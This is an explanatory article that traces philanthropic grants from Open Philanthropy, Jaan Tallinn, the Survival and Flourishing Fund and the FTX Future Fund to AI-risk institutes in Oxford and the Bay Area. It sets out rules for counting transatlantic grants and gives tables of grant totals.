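# Philanthropic money between Oxford institutes and Bay Area AI risk organizations

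## The institutes, the donors and the question

Research on whether artificial intelligence could cause catastrophes, including human extinction, developed largely in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. Small nonprofits and university groups in both places did much of the early work. Some studied the mathematics of keeping a machine under human direction, and others studied how governments should regulate such machines. Universities and public research councils paid for part of this research, and a few rich donors paid for much of the rest. Most of these donors had made their money in technology, and several gave to groups in both Britain and the United States.

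Four funders recur in the public grant records: Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker in San Francisco; the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn and others give; and the short-lived FTX Future Fund. Many of the donors and researchers involved have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how a given amount of money or effort can help others most. Some of them turned to AI because they thought that a risk to everyone now alive, and to everyone who might live later, deserves attention even at a modest probability.

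### The recipients in Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005. He brought philosophers together with mathematicians, economists and computer scientists, and tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. They wrote about AI, engineered pandemics, human enhancement and the search for extraterrestrial life. Open Philanthropy (2017) reported that the institute's revenue was then around £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants. Its funders included the European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust. FHI closed in April 2024.

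The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), also part of the university, opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied unresolved questions that matter to people trying to do the most good. AI was one of many subjects, along with population ethics, animal welfare and the theory of charitable giving.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) builds the effective altruism movement and does almost no AI research of its own. William MacAskill and Toby Ord, both Oxford philosophers, founded it in 2011 as an umbrella for two projects: Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. CEA runs conferences and an online forum and supports local groups. It also makes grants through an arm called EA Funds, as it explains in *What is CEA?*, so it is both a recipient and a donor.

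The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is the youngest of the three research groups in Oxford and the only one still open. It is part of the university's Martin School, and its leaders are Robert Trager, who studies international relations, and Michael Osborne, a specialist in machine learning. Its staff work on regulation and technical standards for the most advanced AI systems and train people for jobs in government and industry.

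### The recipients in the Bay Area

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is older than any of the Oxford groups. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spent its first years mostly on publicizing the problem. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research, under a highly theoretical program called "Agent Foundations". In a long 2016 assessment, Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with being among the first to describe in detail the value alignment problem, the difficulty of giving a machine goals that match what people want. In the same assessment, it put MIRI's budget at about $2 million a year.

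Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Its researchers study machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to defer to them.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches workshops on reasoning and decision-making, and had substantial early support from MIRI. Lightcone Infrastructure, which developed within CFAR's legal entity, runs LessWrong, the forum where much of the Bay Area's argument about AI takes place. The last of the five, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), helps university groups with hiring, purchases and other services that a university would handle slowly, and takes in money for that purpose. It does little research itself. Its partners have included CHAI, FHI and a similar center at Cambridge.

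These organizations are formally separate, but the same people have worked in several of them. Andrew Critch is the extreme case. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's biography of him, he co-founded CFAR and BERI, worked as a research fellow at MIRI and a research scientist at CHAI, and then set up the fund with Tallinn's support. Lightcone is the only one of the five Bay Area organizations missing from that list.

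### The donors

Open Philanthropy is by far the largest of the four sources. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The couple live in the Bay Area, and the money comes from Moskovitz's part in founding Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became independent of GiveWell in June 2017. It recommends grants, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money for them.

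Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It had directed more than $4 billion since 2014, according to its press release (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. Most of the grants that matter for Oxford and the Bay Area date from before the change, so the old name is more useful here.

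The $4 billion is a poor guide to what AI groups received, because Open Philanthropy also pays for malaria nets, farm animal welfare, housing reform and scientific research. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA press kit*, more than 60% of grant dollars from organizations associated with effective altruism went to global health and development between 2012 and 2023. Open Philanthropy's funding for global health has, if anything, grown in absolute terms. With the commitments announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026), it has committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's global health recommendations for the three years from 2026, about as much as it directed to all causes combined in its first eleven years.

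Jaan Tallinn lives in Estonia and made his fortune as one of the engineers who built Skype. His public commitment, *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, covered 2020 to 2024, and he has posted an overview of his giving for each of those years. He began giving before the pledge and has continued since.

Most of Tallinn's grants to these groups in recent years have gone through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which calls itself a "virtual fund" because it runs an application process and advises donors but mostly does not own the money. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI, which had received the money from Tallinn. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives an expected payout of $34.92 million for the 2025 round, and the figure for the main 2026 round is $63.64 million. Both rounds include matching pledges, which the donor pays only if the recipient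 raises money elsewhere.

Tallinn chooses grants with the help of evaluators, twelve of them in 2025, who estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. He enters his own estimates of how far to defer to each evaluator, software combines the two sets of numbers, and he can adjust the result. Other donors have used the process too, including the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Dustin Moskovitz joined in 2026, so some of his money and some of Tallinn's, which had mostly reached these groups by separate routes, now go through the same process.

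The FTX Future Fund had the shortest life. Its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the FTX cryptocurrency exchange from the Bahamas, and a few of his colleagues. It opened in February 2022, committed well over $100 million within months to AI risk, pandemic prevention and other causes, and stopped in November when the exchange went bankrupt. Bankman-Fried had a connection with Oxford before the fund existed, as he sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) until 2019, according to the entry *Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)* on the US watchdog site InfluenceWatch.

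### How to read a grant record

A grant is a gift of money for charitable work. The recipient does not repay it, and the giver gets no ownership stake in return. A foundation, such as Good Ventures, is a charity that exists mainly to make grants, usually from one family's or one company's wealth. A donor-advised fund does a similar job with less administration. The donor pays money into an account at a large public charity, takes the tax deduction at once and gives up legal ownership. The donor can then only advise the host charity where to send the money, though hosts rarely refuse. The Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps such an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in California.

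One line from the fund's grant list, for the first half of 2021, shows most of what a reader needs to know:

| Column in the list | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Jaan Tallinn |
| Organization | Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of FHI |
| Amount | $253,000 |
| Receiving charity | BERI |
| Purpose | General support |

The donor lives in Estonia, the people who would spend the money worked in Oxford, and BERI, the receiving charity, is in Berkeley. A receiving charity is the legal body that accepts a grant on behalf of the project that will spend it. Projects use one when they have no charitable status of their own, or when an American donor finds it simpler to pay an American charity than a foreign university.

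The arrangement is common enough that totals by receiving charity are misleading. Until 2024 CFAR received Lightcone's grants, so such a total would make CFAR look much richer than it was. Totals for CEA are even more misleading, because the charity now called Effective Ventures Foundation used to be called CEA and housed many projects besides the one that runs conferences. A grant of $885,000 in late 2021 with CEA as the receiving charity was for Alpenglow Group, a British policy organization now called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

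"General support", the entry under purpose, means that the recipient may spend the money as it sees fit. Open Philanthropy first gave FHI a grant specifically to hire Piers Millett for work on biosecurity. In March 2017 it gave FHI £1,620,452 in general support, more than the institute's revenue for a year and a half. FHI planned to put £1 million of that into its reserves, which stood at about £327,000. The larger reserves would let it offer someone a job without waiting to hear about the next academic grant. General support gives the recipient more discretion than funding for a named post, so the purpose column is relevant to questions of power between donors and recipients.

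A regrant is a grant made from money another donor supplied. The Survival and Flourishing Fund started with regranted money. Tallinn gave to BERI, and BERI gave about $2 million to the fund. The fund's recommendations in the third quarter of 2019 included $280,000 for 80,000 Hours. Someone who recorded each step as a new gift would count the same dollars three times, and would also have to decide whether the money that reached 80,000 Hours came from Estonia or California.

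### One network, or one set of donors?

Some critics cite the shared funding as evidence that these donors and recipients form a single coordinated network. The careers of the people involved lend that view some support. Nick Beckstead wrote a 2015 paper that FHI lists among its key works, investigated Open Philanthropy's grants to both MIRI and FHI soon afterwards, and later ran the FTX Future Fund. CEA's present chief executive, Zachary Robinson, was previously Open Philanthropy's chief of staff. Others answer that one donor can fund groups that are independent of it and disagree with one another. CEA takes this side in its press kit, which describes effective altruism as a decentralized movement with no formal process of affiliation, but CEA has an obvious interest in the answer. The research is better evidence of independence. Open Philanthropy helped to pay GPI's running costs, and GPI's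 publications include David Thorstad's "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" and his "High Risk, Low Reward", which attacks the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Both papers dispute premises behind much of the AI risk funding. They do not settle the matter, since a donor may tolerate dissent that it could stop.

People dispute both how much money moved and what power came with it. Grant records can largely establish the amounts, provided one tracks receiving charities and regrants. They are much weaker evidence about power, because a grant list shows the same entry whether the donor deferred to the recipient or dictated to it.

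MIRI's dealings with Open Philanthropy in 2016 illustrate the difference between dependence, influence and control. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. That share is a measure of dependence, the part of an organization's income that comes from a given donor. Open Philanthropy had also considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but held back because its reviewers thought MIRI's main research program was unlikely to reduce the risk much. This gave MIRI a financial reason to do other work. A donor has this kind of influence when it makes some choices more attractive than others but the recipient still chooses. Control would have required the power to make MIRI drop the program, or to replace its leaders, against its wishes.

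The distinction between influence and control is clear enough when a donor supplies a quarter of the budget and the recipient has a year's reserves, as MIRI did. It is less clear when one donor supplies nearly everything, because the group can legally refuse the donor but may not survive doing so. How much influence differed from control in Oxford and the Bay Area therefore depended partly on each donor's share of the budget.

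## Deciding which grants count as crossing the Atlantic

Calculating a donor's share of a budget, or how much money moved between Oxford and California, requires adding up grants. Two careful people can use the same public records and reach totals that differ by tens of millions of dollars. They may disagree about where a grant came from and where it went, which organizations to include, or what amount to record when the donor later enlarged the grant.

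### Where a grant starts and ends

Someone counting these grants could go by where the donor lives, where the donor's fund is legally based, where the receiving charity is, or where people do the work. The first two are both in the Bay Area for Open Philanthropy but on different continents for Jaan Tallinn.

In the first half of 2020 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $290,000 for LessWrong from its own account in Silicon Valley and another $110,000 from Jaan Tallinn. The money in the account had also come from Tallinn, by way of BERI. The full $400,000 went from Estonia to Berkeley if a grant starts where the donor lives, but only $110,000 crossed the Atlantic if it starts where the fund is, since the rest was already in California. The second answer has a legal argument behind it, because the money in the account was no longer Tallinn's, but the donor's home is a better guide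 to where the money came from.

The receiving charity is a less reliable guide to whether a grant crossed the Atlantic. In the first half of 2021, Tallinn gave $478,000 to the "BERI-FHI Collaboration", with BERI as the receiving charity. A few months earlier, his $30,000 for the Research Scholars Programme, an FHI scheme for early-career researchers, had gone straight to the University of Oxford. Both grants supported FHI, but only the one paid through BERI appears to involve America. The receiving charity can also change from year to year. Tallinn's $12,000 for 80,000 Hours in late 2023 went to the British Effective Ventures Foundation, and his $200,000 in 2024 went to its American counterpart, but this change is not evidence that any of the careers advisers had moved.

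Grants cannot always be counted by receiving charity. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (October 2023)* lists $3,078,461 for two grants, one through Effective Ventures Foundation and one through the university, without giving the amount of each. All of the money was for GPI's running costs in Oxford, so it can still be counted by place of work.

Some grants are hard to classify by place of work. In July 2017, according to Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI*, Yale received $299,320 for research led by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who planned to do part of it at FHI over the following year. The money was for two research assistants, travel and conferences. Open Philanthropy explained that it was also for salary, relocation and health insurance connected with Dafoe's work in Oxford. Counting all or none of the grant as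 Oxford money would be wrong, but the grant description does not divide the sum between the two universities. Leaving it out is simpler than estimating a split, and the error cannot exceed $299,320.

The most useful method is to treat a grant as starting where the donor is based and ending where the work is done, with the receiving charity noted as the route. On that basis, Open Philanthropy's grants to Oxford crossed the Atlantic eastward, and Tallinn's grants to Berkeley crossed it westward. Tallinn's grants to Oxford did not cross it, because he lives in Europe, even though much of his giving passes through California.

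When a reader asked why a European spent so much in the United States, Tallinn (2025) answered in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that that was where the options were. He added that when he became interested in AI safety, nearly everyone who knew about it was in the Bay Area, apart from a few people at FHI.

The total amount of money that crossed the Atlantic is therefore a poor measure of dependence. FHI depended on Jaan Tallinn's money just as much whether it came from Estonia or San Francisco, so any calculation of his share of its budget has to include the Oxford grants that the transatlantic total leaves out.

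### Which organizations to include

The narrow count covers only research groups. In Oxford, these are FHI, GPI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and smaller university projects that a donor classed as work on AI risk. In the Bay Area, they are MIRI and CHAI. The wide count adds movement charities and groups that left the university or developed alongside it. In Oxford, it mainly adds CEA and 80,000 Hours. In the Bay Area, it adds CFAR, Lightcone and BERI.

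How to count a grant to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) depends on the grant's date. Dafoe founded GovAI in 2018 as part of FHI. According to its own history, it succeeded two earlier groups, one in Oxford and one at Yale. In 2021 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offered Dafoe a senior job, and Oxford University told him he could not hold both posts. GovAI became an independent nonprofit that October and said this had prompted the change.

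GovAI changed little at first after it left FHI. It stayed in the same Oxford building as FHI, GPI and CEA, and its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, also led FHI's AI governance team. Its link with Oxford was much weaker by June 2025, when it announced a new London office. The narrow count includes GovAI only while it was part of FHI, and the wide count includes it throughout. Keeping it in the narrow count for another year or two would also be reasonable, since the people and the building were the same, but using the date of independence avoids having to judge when an office stopped being an Oxford office.

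80,000 Hours moved in the other direction. In an interview published by the organization, co-founder Benjamin Todd recalled that its first office was a balcony above an Oxford college's dining hall. It moved to the Bay Area in 2016, completing the move by October according to *The SF Bay Area*, a history on LessWrong. Under a strict rule about place of work, it would count as an Oxford organization before the move and a Californian one after it. The wide count keeps it with Oxford throughout because of its origins and its long connection with CEA. This is somewhat inaccurate for the years in California, when American grants to 80,000 Hours paid for work in America. Those grants belong in the Oxford side's wide total but not in a total of Atlantic crossings.

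The other doubtful groups are newer. Nick Bostrom's Macrostrategy Research Initiative is the closest to a continuation of FHI. It became a British company in August 2023, eight months before FHI closed, with a director who had worked at FHI and GPI, according to the forum post *Nick Bostrom's website now lists him as "Principal Researcher, Macrostrategy Research Initiative"*. Bostrom gives an address on St Giles, in central Oxford. Forethought Research, where William MacAskill works, is another independent Oxford group, which studies how society might handle very capable AI. Both groups go in the wide count because they are outside the university, and putting them in the narrow count would require a different rule for GovAI. There is still a good argument for the narrow count, since both do research in Oxford. The choice hardly affects the totals, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list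 has $230,000 for Bostrom's group and $103,000 for Forethought.

The decision matters more for the Oxford China Policy Lab, which studies the dangers of US-China rivalry, including over AI. The fund's entries for the lab since 2022 total about $2.4 million before matching pledges, and Moskovitz supplied more than half of that in 2026 alone. The lab is also in the wide count only. Its work is in Oxford, but every entry lists BERI as the receiving charity.

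A single grant can dominate the wide count. Open Philanthropy listed a grant of $23,212,677 to Effective Ventures Foundation for an event venue. This was nearly twice its largest award to FHI, and it paid for a building rather than research. Any wide total for Oxford should be reported both with and without this grant.

On the Bay Area side, both counts leave out newer laboratories such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. Including them would add a great deal to the totals, since Tallinn gave the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team $3,247,000 in a single round in 2023. The counts therefore cover older organizations with long connections to Oxford and understate what the Bay Area as a whole received.

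### What the records contain and omit

Open Philanthropy described its old database as a list of the grants and investments it had "recommended". A recommendation usually led to a payment, but the two amounts could differ. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a series of awards to FHI worth up to £13,428,434 over three years. It had committed $12,250,810 by the last update in January 2021, and the rest depended on whether FHI could hire people. Good Ventures' entry for the same awards, last updated in September 2019, lists a maximum £100,000 lower and a commitment $184,000 lower. Both entries were correct when published, but counting the maximum would include money that FHI may never have received.

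Amendments also leave contradictions inside single entries. Longterm Wiki's *Oxford AI Safety Initiative — Office Access*, which copies an Open Philanthropy record, has $18,000 in the amount column and about $30,520 in the description. Open Philanthropy changed the amount in September 2025, and probably only one of the two figures was updated.

Awards that cover several years appear as one sum. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* lists $5,423,018 under March 2025, but the money is for four years, or roughly $1.36 million a year. Comparing the whole sum with the initiative's 2025 budget would overstate its dependence on Open Philanthropy about fourfold.

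Exchange rates add a smaller uncertainty. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* gives a figure of $3,112,969 for a grant of February 2018. The fuller text in Longterm Wiki's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* shows that the commitment was £2,410,953 in annual installments over five years, and that the dollar figure was an estimate that depended on each year's exchange rate. Open Philanthropy's other Oxford grants imply rates between about $1.23 and $1.33 to the pound. At those rates the GPI grant would have cost between $2.97 million and $3.20 million, so it is misleading to give the figure to the dollar.

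In *Our process for publishing grant pages*, Open Philanthropy explained that it published almost all of its grants but withheld some for reasons of safety, privacy or impact. Its example for impact was grants to groups working on contentious political issues, whose opponents could use the information. If it withheld any AI policy grants for that reason, the records would understate funding for policy groups but not for theoretical research groups. Open Philanthropy also combined some similar grants into one entry, and in 2023 it stopped naming most individual recipients and removed some names from older grants. The database can therefore include money for a particular Oxford researcher that outsiders cannot connect with Oxford.

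Open Philanthropy's grant records became harder to search when it was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Each of its programs became a fund that other donors can join, with its own list of grants "rather than sharing one centralized database", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Each list goes back through the fund's history and includes most of its grants, usually added within a few months of the decision, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. The organization wrote short summaries of most grants until mid-2025. These are still online and are useful because they often give the amount in pounds, the number of years and the receiving charity.

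Anyone counting these grants now has to choose which funds to search. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, for example, used two, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the GCR Opportunities Fund, and its author did not know the total value of the nonpublic grants. The source of the money in recent entries also needs more careful checking, because Coefficient Giving now directs a good deal of money from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz.

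The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list is better because it is still a single list, runs from 2019 to the main round of 2026, and has separate columns for the donor, the organization and the receiving charity. However, it gives rounds rather than payment dates, and it too lists recommendations. Matching pledges are the main risk of error. MIRI's $1,607,000 entry for 2025 is entirely a matching pledge, so the true figure is zero if MIRI raised nothing elsewhere.

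The list also has two identical lines from 2024, each for $100,000 to Jacob Lagerros through CFAR to build prototype hardware. They could be two grants or one grant entered twice.

Tallinn gives more than the fund's list includes. The 2024 entries that name him as the source add up to about $39 million, but he put his grants for that year at $51 million, excluding overheads. Timing may explain part of the gap, since he said some of the 2024 grants were slow to go out. The rest presumably reached recipients by other routes. His yearly overviews are useful for checking the total, but the fund's list is better for tracing particular grants.

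The FTX Future Fund's records end in November 2022, when the fund shut down. They list commitments, some of which the fund never paid.

### A search for "University of Oxford"

Open Philanthropy's old database lists twelve grants under the University of Oxford's name, worth $18,277,143 in total. Less than half of that money is related to AI risk or effective altruism.

| Grant to the University of Oxford | Amount | Where it belongs |
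|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $5,423,018 | Narrow count |
| Replication of research on language models | $622,167 | Narrow count |
| Global politics of AI | $429,770 | Narrow count |
| AI cybersecurity project | $264,666 | Narrow count |
| New office for effective altruism organizations | $776,271 | Wide count only |
| Malaria: vaccine development, vaccine manufacturing and antibodies | $9,299,915 | Neither |
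| Hepatitis C research | $1,353,450 | Neither |
| Genetic engineering attribution, a doctoral student in biosecurity, and animal welfare research | $107,886 | Neither |

Three malaria grants make up just over half of the $18.3 million total: two for vaccines, of $4,296,130 and $4,703,785, and a third of $300,000. Oxford's malaria researchers have no part in the dispute about AI funding, so a critic who quoted the full total as funding for Oxford's AI institutes would be counting money that went to malaria work. The narrow count includes only $6,739,621.

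The two biosecurity grants in the last row are harder to classify, because FHI also worked on pandemics. But neither title includes FHI's name, and the grants total only $66,086.

The search also misses more than $34 million in grants to the university, much more than it wrongly includes. Open Philanthropy filed eight awards, totaling $20,439,235, under "Future of Humanity Institute", although FHI was part of the university. That is more than everything filed under the university's own name. Open Philanthropy's entries for GPI, also part of the university, include four grants from 2021 to 2023 worth $11,214,750 in total, as well as the five-year grant of 2018.

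Searching for FHI instead still misses some grants. A 2018 grant of $429,770 supported Dafoe's work on the global politics of AI. Dafoe was by then a professor at Oxford, and Open Philanthropy stated that he would lead the work at FHI, but the grant is under the university's name and missing from the FHI list. A grant of $2,537,600 to GovAI after it became independent is under GovAI's own name, so neither search would find it. Anyone counting the grants has to search for every name an organization has used and then read the descriptions.

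Since Open Philanthropy changed its name, the same exercise also means searching several funds. It spread FHI's eight awards over four subject categories, including biosecurity and a general category for global catastrophic risks. The AI category alone accounts for $1,995,425, about a tenth of the total.

### The counting rules

- **Place.** A grant starts on the donor's side of the Atlantic and ends where the recipients do the work. The receiving charity is the route. Grants with an unclear division of work, such as Dafoe's at Yale, stay out of the total.

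- **Membership.** An organization's position at the time of the grant decides which count it enters. GovAI's grants through BERI in early 2021 are in the narrow count because it was still part of FHI. Its $591,000 in the second half of that year, through the charity then called CEA, is in the wide count only.

- **Amount.** The latest amended figure replaces earlier ones, and a sum that the donor has committed takes precedence over a maximum. Dollar figures use the donor's own conversion, with no adjustment for inflation. Matching pledges remain separate unless there is evidence that the donor paid them.

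- **Year.** Totals assign an award to the year in which the donor made it. Estimates of dependence spread it evenly over the years it was meant to cover.

- **Double counting.** Each sum counts once, as a gift from the original donor to the organization that finally spends it, however many regrants came between. A grant that appears in both Open Philanthropy's records and Good Ventures' is one grant, and so is one that appears in both the fund's list and Tallinn's overview. Moskovitz's grants through the fund in 2026 need the same check against Coefficient Giving's lists. Identical lines count once unless something else shows that there were two payments.

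- **Overlapping descriptions.** Open Philanthropy wrote that its 2017 grant to FHI "conceptually encompasses" the earlier one for Piers Millett's post. The database has separate amounts for the two, so both count. If the larger figure already included the smaller, the total is too high by $115,652.

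## Counting Open Philanthropy's grants on both sides

By the narrow count, Open Philanthropy awarded about $45.3 million to research groups in Oxford between 2016 and 2025, and about $35.3 million to MIRI and CHAI, the two research groups on the Bay Area side. Oxford's lead is surprising, since Open Philanthropy is based in San Francisco, but it depends on the grants to GPI, where AI was one subject among many. Newer Californian groups, which the narrow count leaves out, have received more than both sides combined.

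### Oxford's research groups

Eight of the nineteen awards below went to FHI and six to GPI. Open Philanthropy listed FHI's awards from newest to oldest, so the doctoral positions and the first Research Scholars grant date from sometime between July 2018 and 2021.

| Date | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | FHI | Hiring Piers Millett for biosecurity research | $115,652 |
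| March 2017 | FHI | General support | $1,995,425 |
| February 2018 | GPI | General support, five years | $3,112,969 |
| July 2018 | FHI | AI, biosecurity and long-term strategy, three years | $12,250,810 |
| 2018 | University of Oxford | Allan Dafoe's work on the global politics of AI | $429,770 |
| 2018–2021 | FHI | New doctoral positions | $939,263 |
| 2018–2021 | FHI | Research Scholars Programme | $1,586,224 |
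| 2020 | GovAI, then part of FHI | Visits by three researchers | $450,000 |
| 2020 | GPI | General support | $3,298,715 |
| 2021 | GPI | General support | $3,333,997 |
| 2021 | FHI | Early-career researchers, two years | $3,121,861 |
| 2021 | FHI | Survey of economists | $30,000 |
| November 2021 | FHI | Administration and operations | $400,000 |
| 2022 | GPI | General support | $2,296,001 |
| 2023 | GPI | General support | $2,506,291 |
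| October 2023 | GPI | General support | $3,078,461 |
| November 2024 | University of Oxford | Protecting advanced AI systems from theft, two years | $264,666 |
| March 2025 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Technical AI governance program, four years | $5,423,018 |
| Year unclear | University of Oxford | Replication of research on language models | $622,167 |
| **Total** | | | **$45,255,290** |

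The July 2018 award makes up 60% of FHI's $20,439,235. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, the largest parts of the award were for a training program led by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt and for staff in biosecurity and AI governance. Some of FHI's money therefore paid for work on pandemics, but the award description does not give the split.

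GPI's six grants total $17,626,434. Open Philanthropy filed three of them under "Other Areas" and three under "Global Catastrophic Risks", and none under AI. Without GPI, Oxford's narrow total falls to $27.6 million, well below the Bay Area's. This lower figure is the better estimate of what Open Philanthropy spent on Oxford's AI research, though the true amount may be lower still. The total with GPI better measures how much the university groups relied on a single donor, because GPI had to pay its staff whatever they studied.

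The 2020 grant to GovAI went through BERI in Berkeley, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)*, so it is not among FHI's eight awards.

The total almost certainly does not count the money for Millett's post twice, even though the 2017 grant "conceptually encompasses" the earlier one. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists the smaller grant separately, dated six months before the larger. Open Philanthropy reported that the 2017 money was for FHI's reserves and new junior staff, which leaves no obvious room for Millett's post. "Conceptually" probably refers to the reasoning, since Open Philanthropy explained the case for both grants on one page. Its description of the 2018 award also lists them as two grants, one for biosecurity in 2016 and one for general support in 2017.

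### MIRI and CHAI

| Date | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | MIRI | General support | $500,000 |
| August 2016 | CHAI | Launch of the center, five years | $5,555,550 |
| October 2017 | MIRI | General support, three years | $3,750,000 |
| 2018 | MIRI | Retraining programmers for AI safety work | $150,000 |
| February 2019 | MIRI | General support, two years | $2,652,500 |
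| November 2019 | CHAI | Student and postdoctoral research, two years | $200,000 |
| November 2019 | CHAI, through BERI | Machine learning researchers and other support | $705,000 |
| February 2020 | MIRI | General support, two years | $7,703,750 |
| January 2021 | CHAI | Research and student training, five years | $11,955,246 |
| February 2022 | CHAI, through BERI | Computing cluster | $1,126,160 |
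| 2022–2025 | CHAI, through BERI | Interns, two years | $1,050,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$35,348,206** |

MIRI's four general support grants total $14,606,250, about $5.8 million less than FHI received. With the retraining program, MIRI's total is $14,756,250. This agrees with the EA Forum entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which lists Open Philanthropy's funding as over $14.7 million as of July 2022.

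CHAI received $20.6 million, almost exactly as much as FHI, and both got most of their money in one award. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* describes CHAI's award as a renewal of the 2016 grant, with increased funding to expand its research and train more students. CHAI's total is a minimum because it leaves out BERI's earlier grants for the center. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* mentions two of them, from July 2017 and January 2019. To close the gap with Oxford, the omitted grants would have to total nearly $10 million, more than three times the BERI grants in the table.

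A difference in the counting rules has a larger effect. The narrow count includes small AI projects anywhere in Oxford University but only CHAI at Berkeley. In the first half of 2025 alone, Open Philanthropy awarded the University of California, Berkeley, $4,764,597 for other AI work. Good Ventures lists $3,390,000 of this for a test of how well AI systems carry out cyberattacks. Including these grants would cut Oxford's lead from $9.9 million to about $5.1 million, and including Berkeley's other AI grants from earlier years would reduce it further. The fairest conclusion is that the older research groups in the two places received similar amounts.

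### Who paid for MIRI's largest grant?

Open Philanthropy put MIRI's February 2020 grant at $7,703,750, while Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* gives $6,243,750, which is $1,460,000 less.

The difference first appeared to be British money. In its announcement that April, MIRI (2020) wrote that Open Philanthropy's main funders had supplied about $6.24 million. The remaining $1.46 million came through a new partnership with Ben Delo, the British co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Delo, who was advised by Longview Philanthropy (formerly Effective Giving UK), had apparently used a San Francisco grantmaker to support research in Berkeley.

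MIRI later added a correction. Open Philanthropy had decided not to go ahead with the partnership, and unnamed "other funders" had provided the money. The size of the grant stayed the same.

The $1.46 million should therefore stay out of any total of money moving from Britain to California. It probably did not come from Good Ventures either, since MIRI distinguished the "other funders" from Open Philanthropy's main ones, and Good Ventures' entry has the lower figure. Good Ventures may, however, have covered the gap and never updated its entry. The full $7,703,750 is best counted as a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended, but only $6,243,750 of it as money from Moskovitz and Tuna. That puts MIRI's total from the couple at about $13.3 million instead of $14.8 million.

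MIRI's announcement also shows that spreading grants evenly over their term is only approximate. MIRI expected about $1.06 million in 2020 as the second half of its 2019 grant, whereas an exact half would have been $1.33 million.

### Movement charities and offices

The wide count favors Oxford much more strongly.

| Side | Recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Research groups (narrow count) | $45,255,290 |
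| Oxford | CEA, Effective Ventures, EA Funds and Giving What We Can | $14,353,921 |
| Oxford | GovAI after it left FHI | $8,824,952 |
| Oxford | 80,000 Hours, two grants in 2022 | $4,250,000 |
| Oxford | Shared offices | $3,431,661 |
| **Oxford** | **Wide total without Wytham Abbey** | **$76,115,824** |
| Oxford | Wytham Abbey | $23,212,677 |
| **Oxford** | **Wide total with Wytham Abbey** | **$99,328,501** |
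| Bay Area | MIRI and CHAI (narrow count) | $35,348,206 |
| Bay Area | Lightcone | $7,500,000 |
| Bay Area | CFAR | $3,599,000 |
| Bay Area | BERI | $1,362,400 |
| **Bay Area** | **Wide total** | **$47,809,606** |

Both wide totals are minimums, and Oxford's is probably further below the true figure because it includes only two of the grants to 80,000 Hours. Oxford's total also leaves out about $27 million that Open Philanthropy gave to CEA and EA Funds for regranting or offices at Harvard. The largest item in the second row is $11,425,000 in general support for Effective Ventures in December 2022.

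Open Philanthropy listed three grants to GovAI in the first half of 2025. Two were in February, $2,995,207 for general support and $441,613 for bringing people into AI governance, and the third was $2,800,000 in June. Together they exceed the four-year award to the Oxford Martin initiative. Part of this money presumably paid for work in London, where GovAI was opening an office.

One of the office grants arguably belongs to FHI. In December 2022, Effective Ventures received £1.5 million (about $1.84 million) for FHI's office space in Oxford. FHI shared the space with several other organizations, according to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space*, so the grant stays in the wide count. Assigning all of it to FHI would raise the institute's total by 9%. Two later grants for an Oxford office were smaller, at about $320,000 in 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Effective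 Ventures Foundation — Office Space (2023)*, and $500,000 in 2024.

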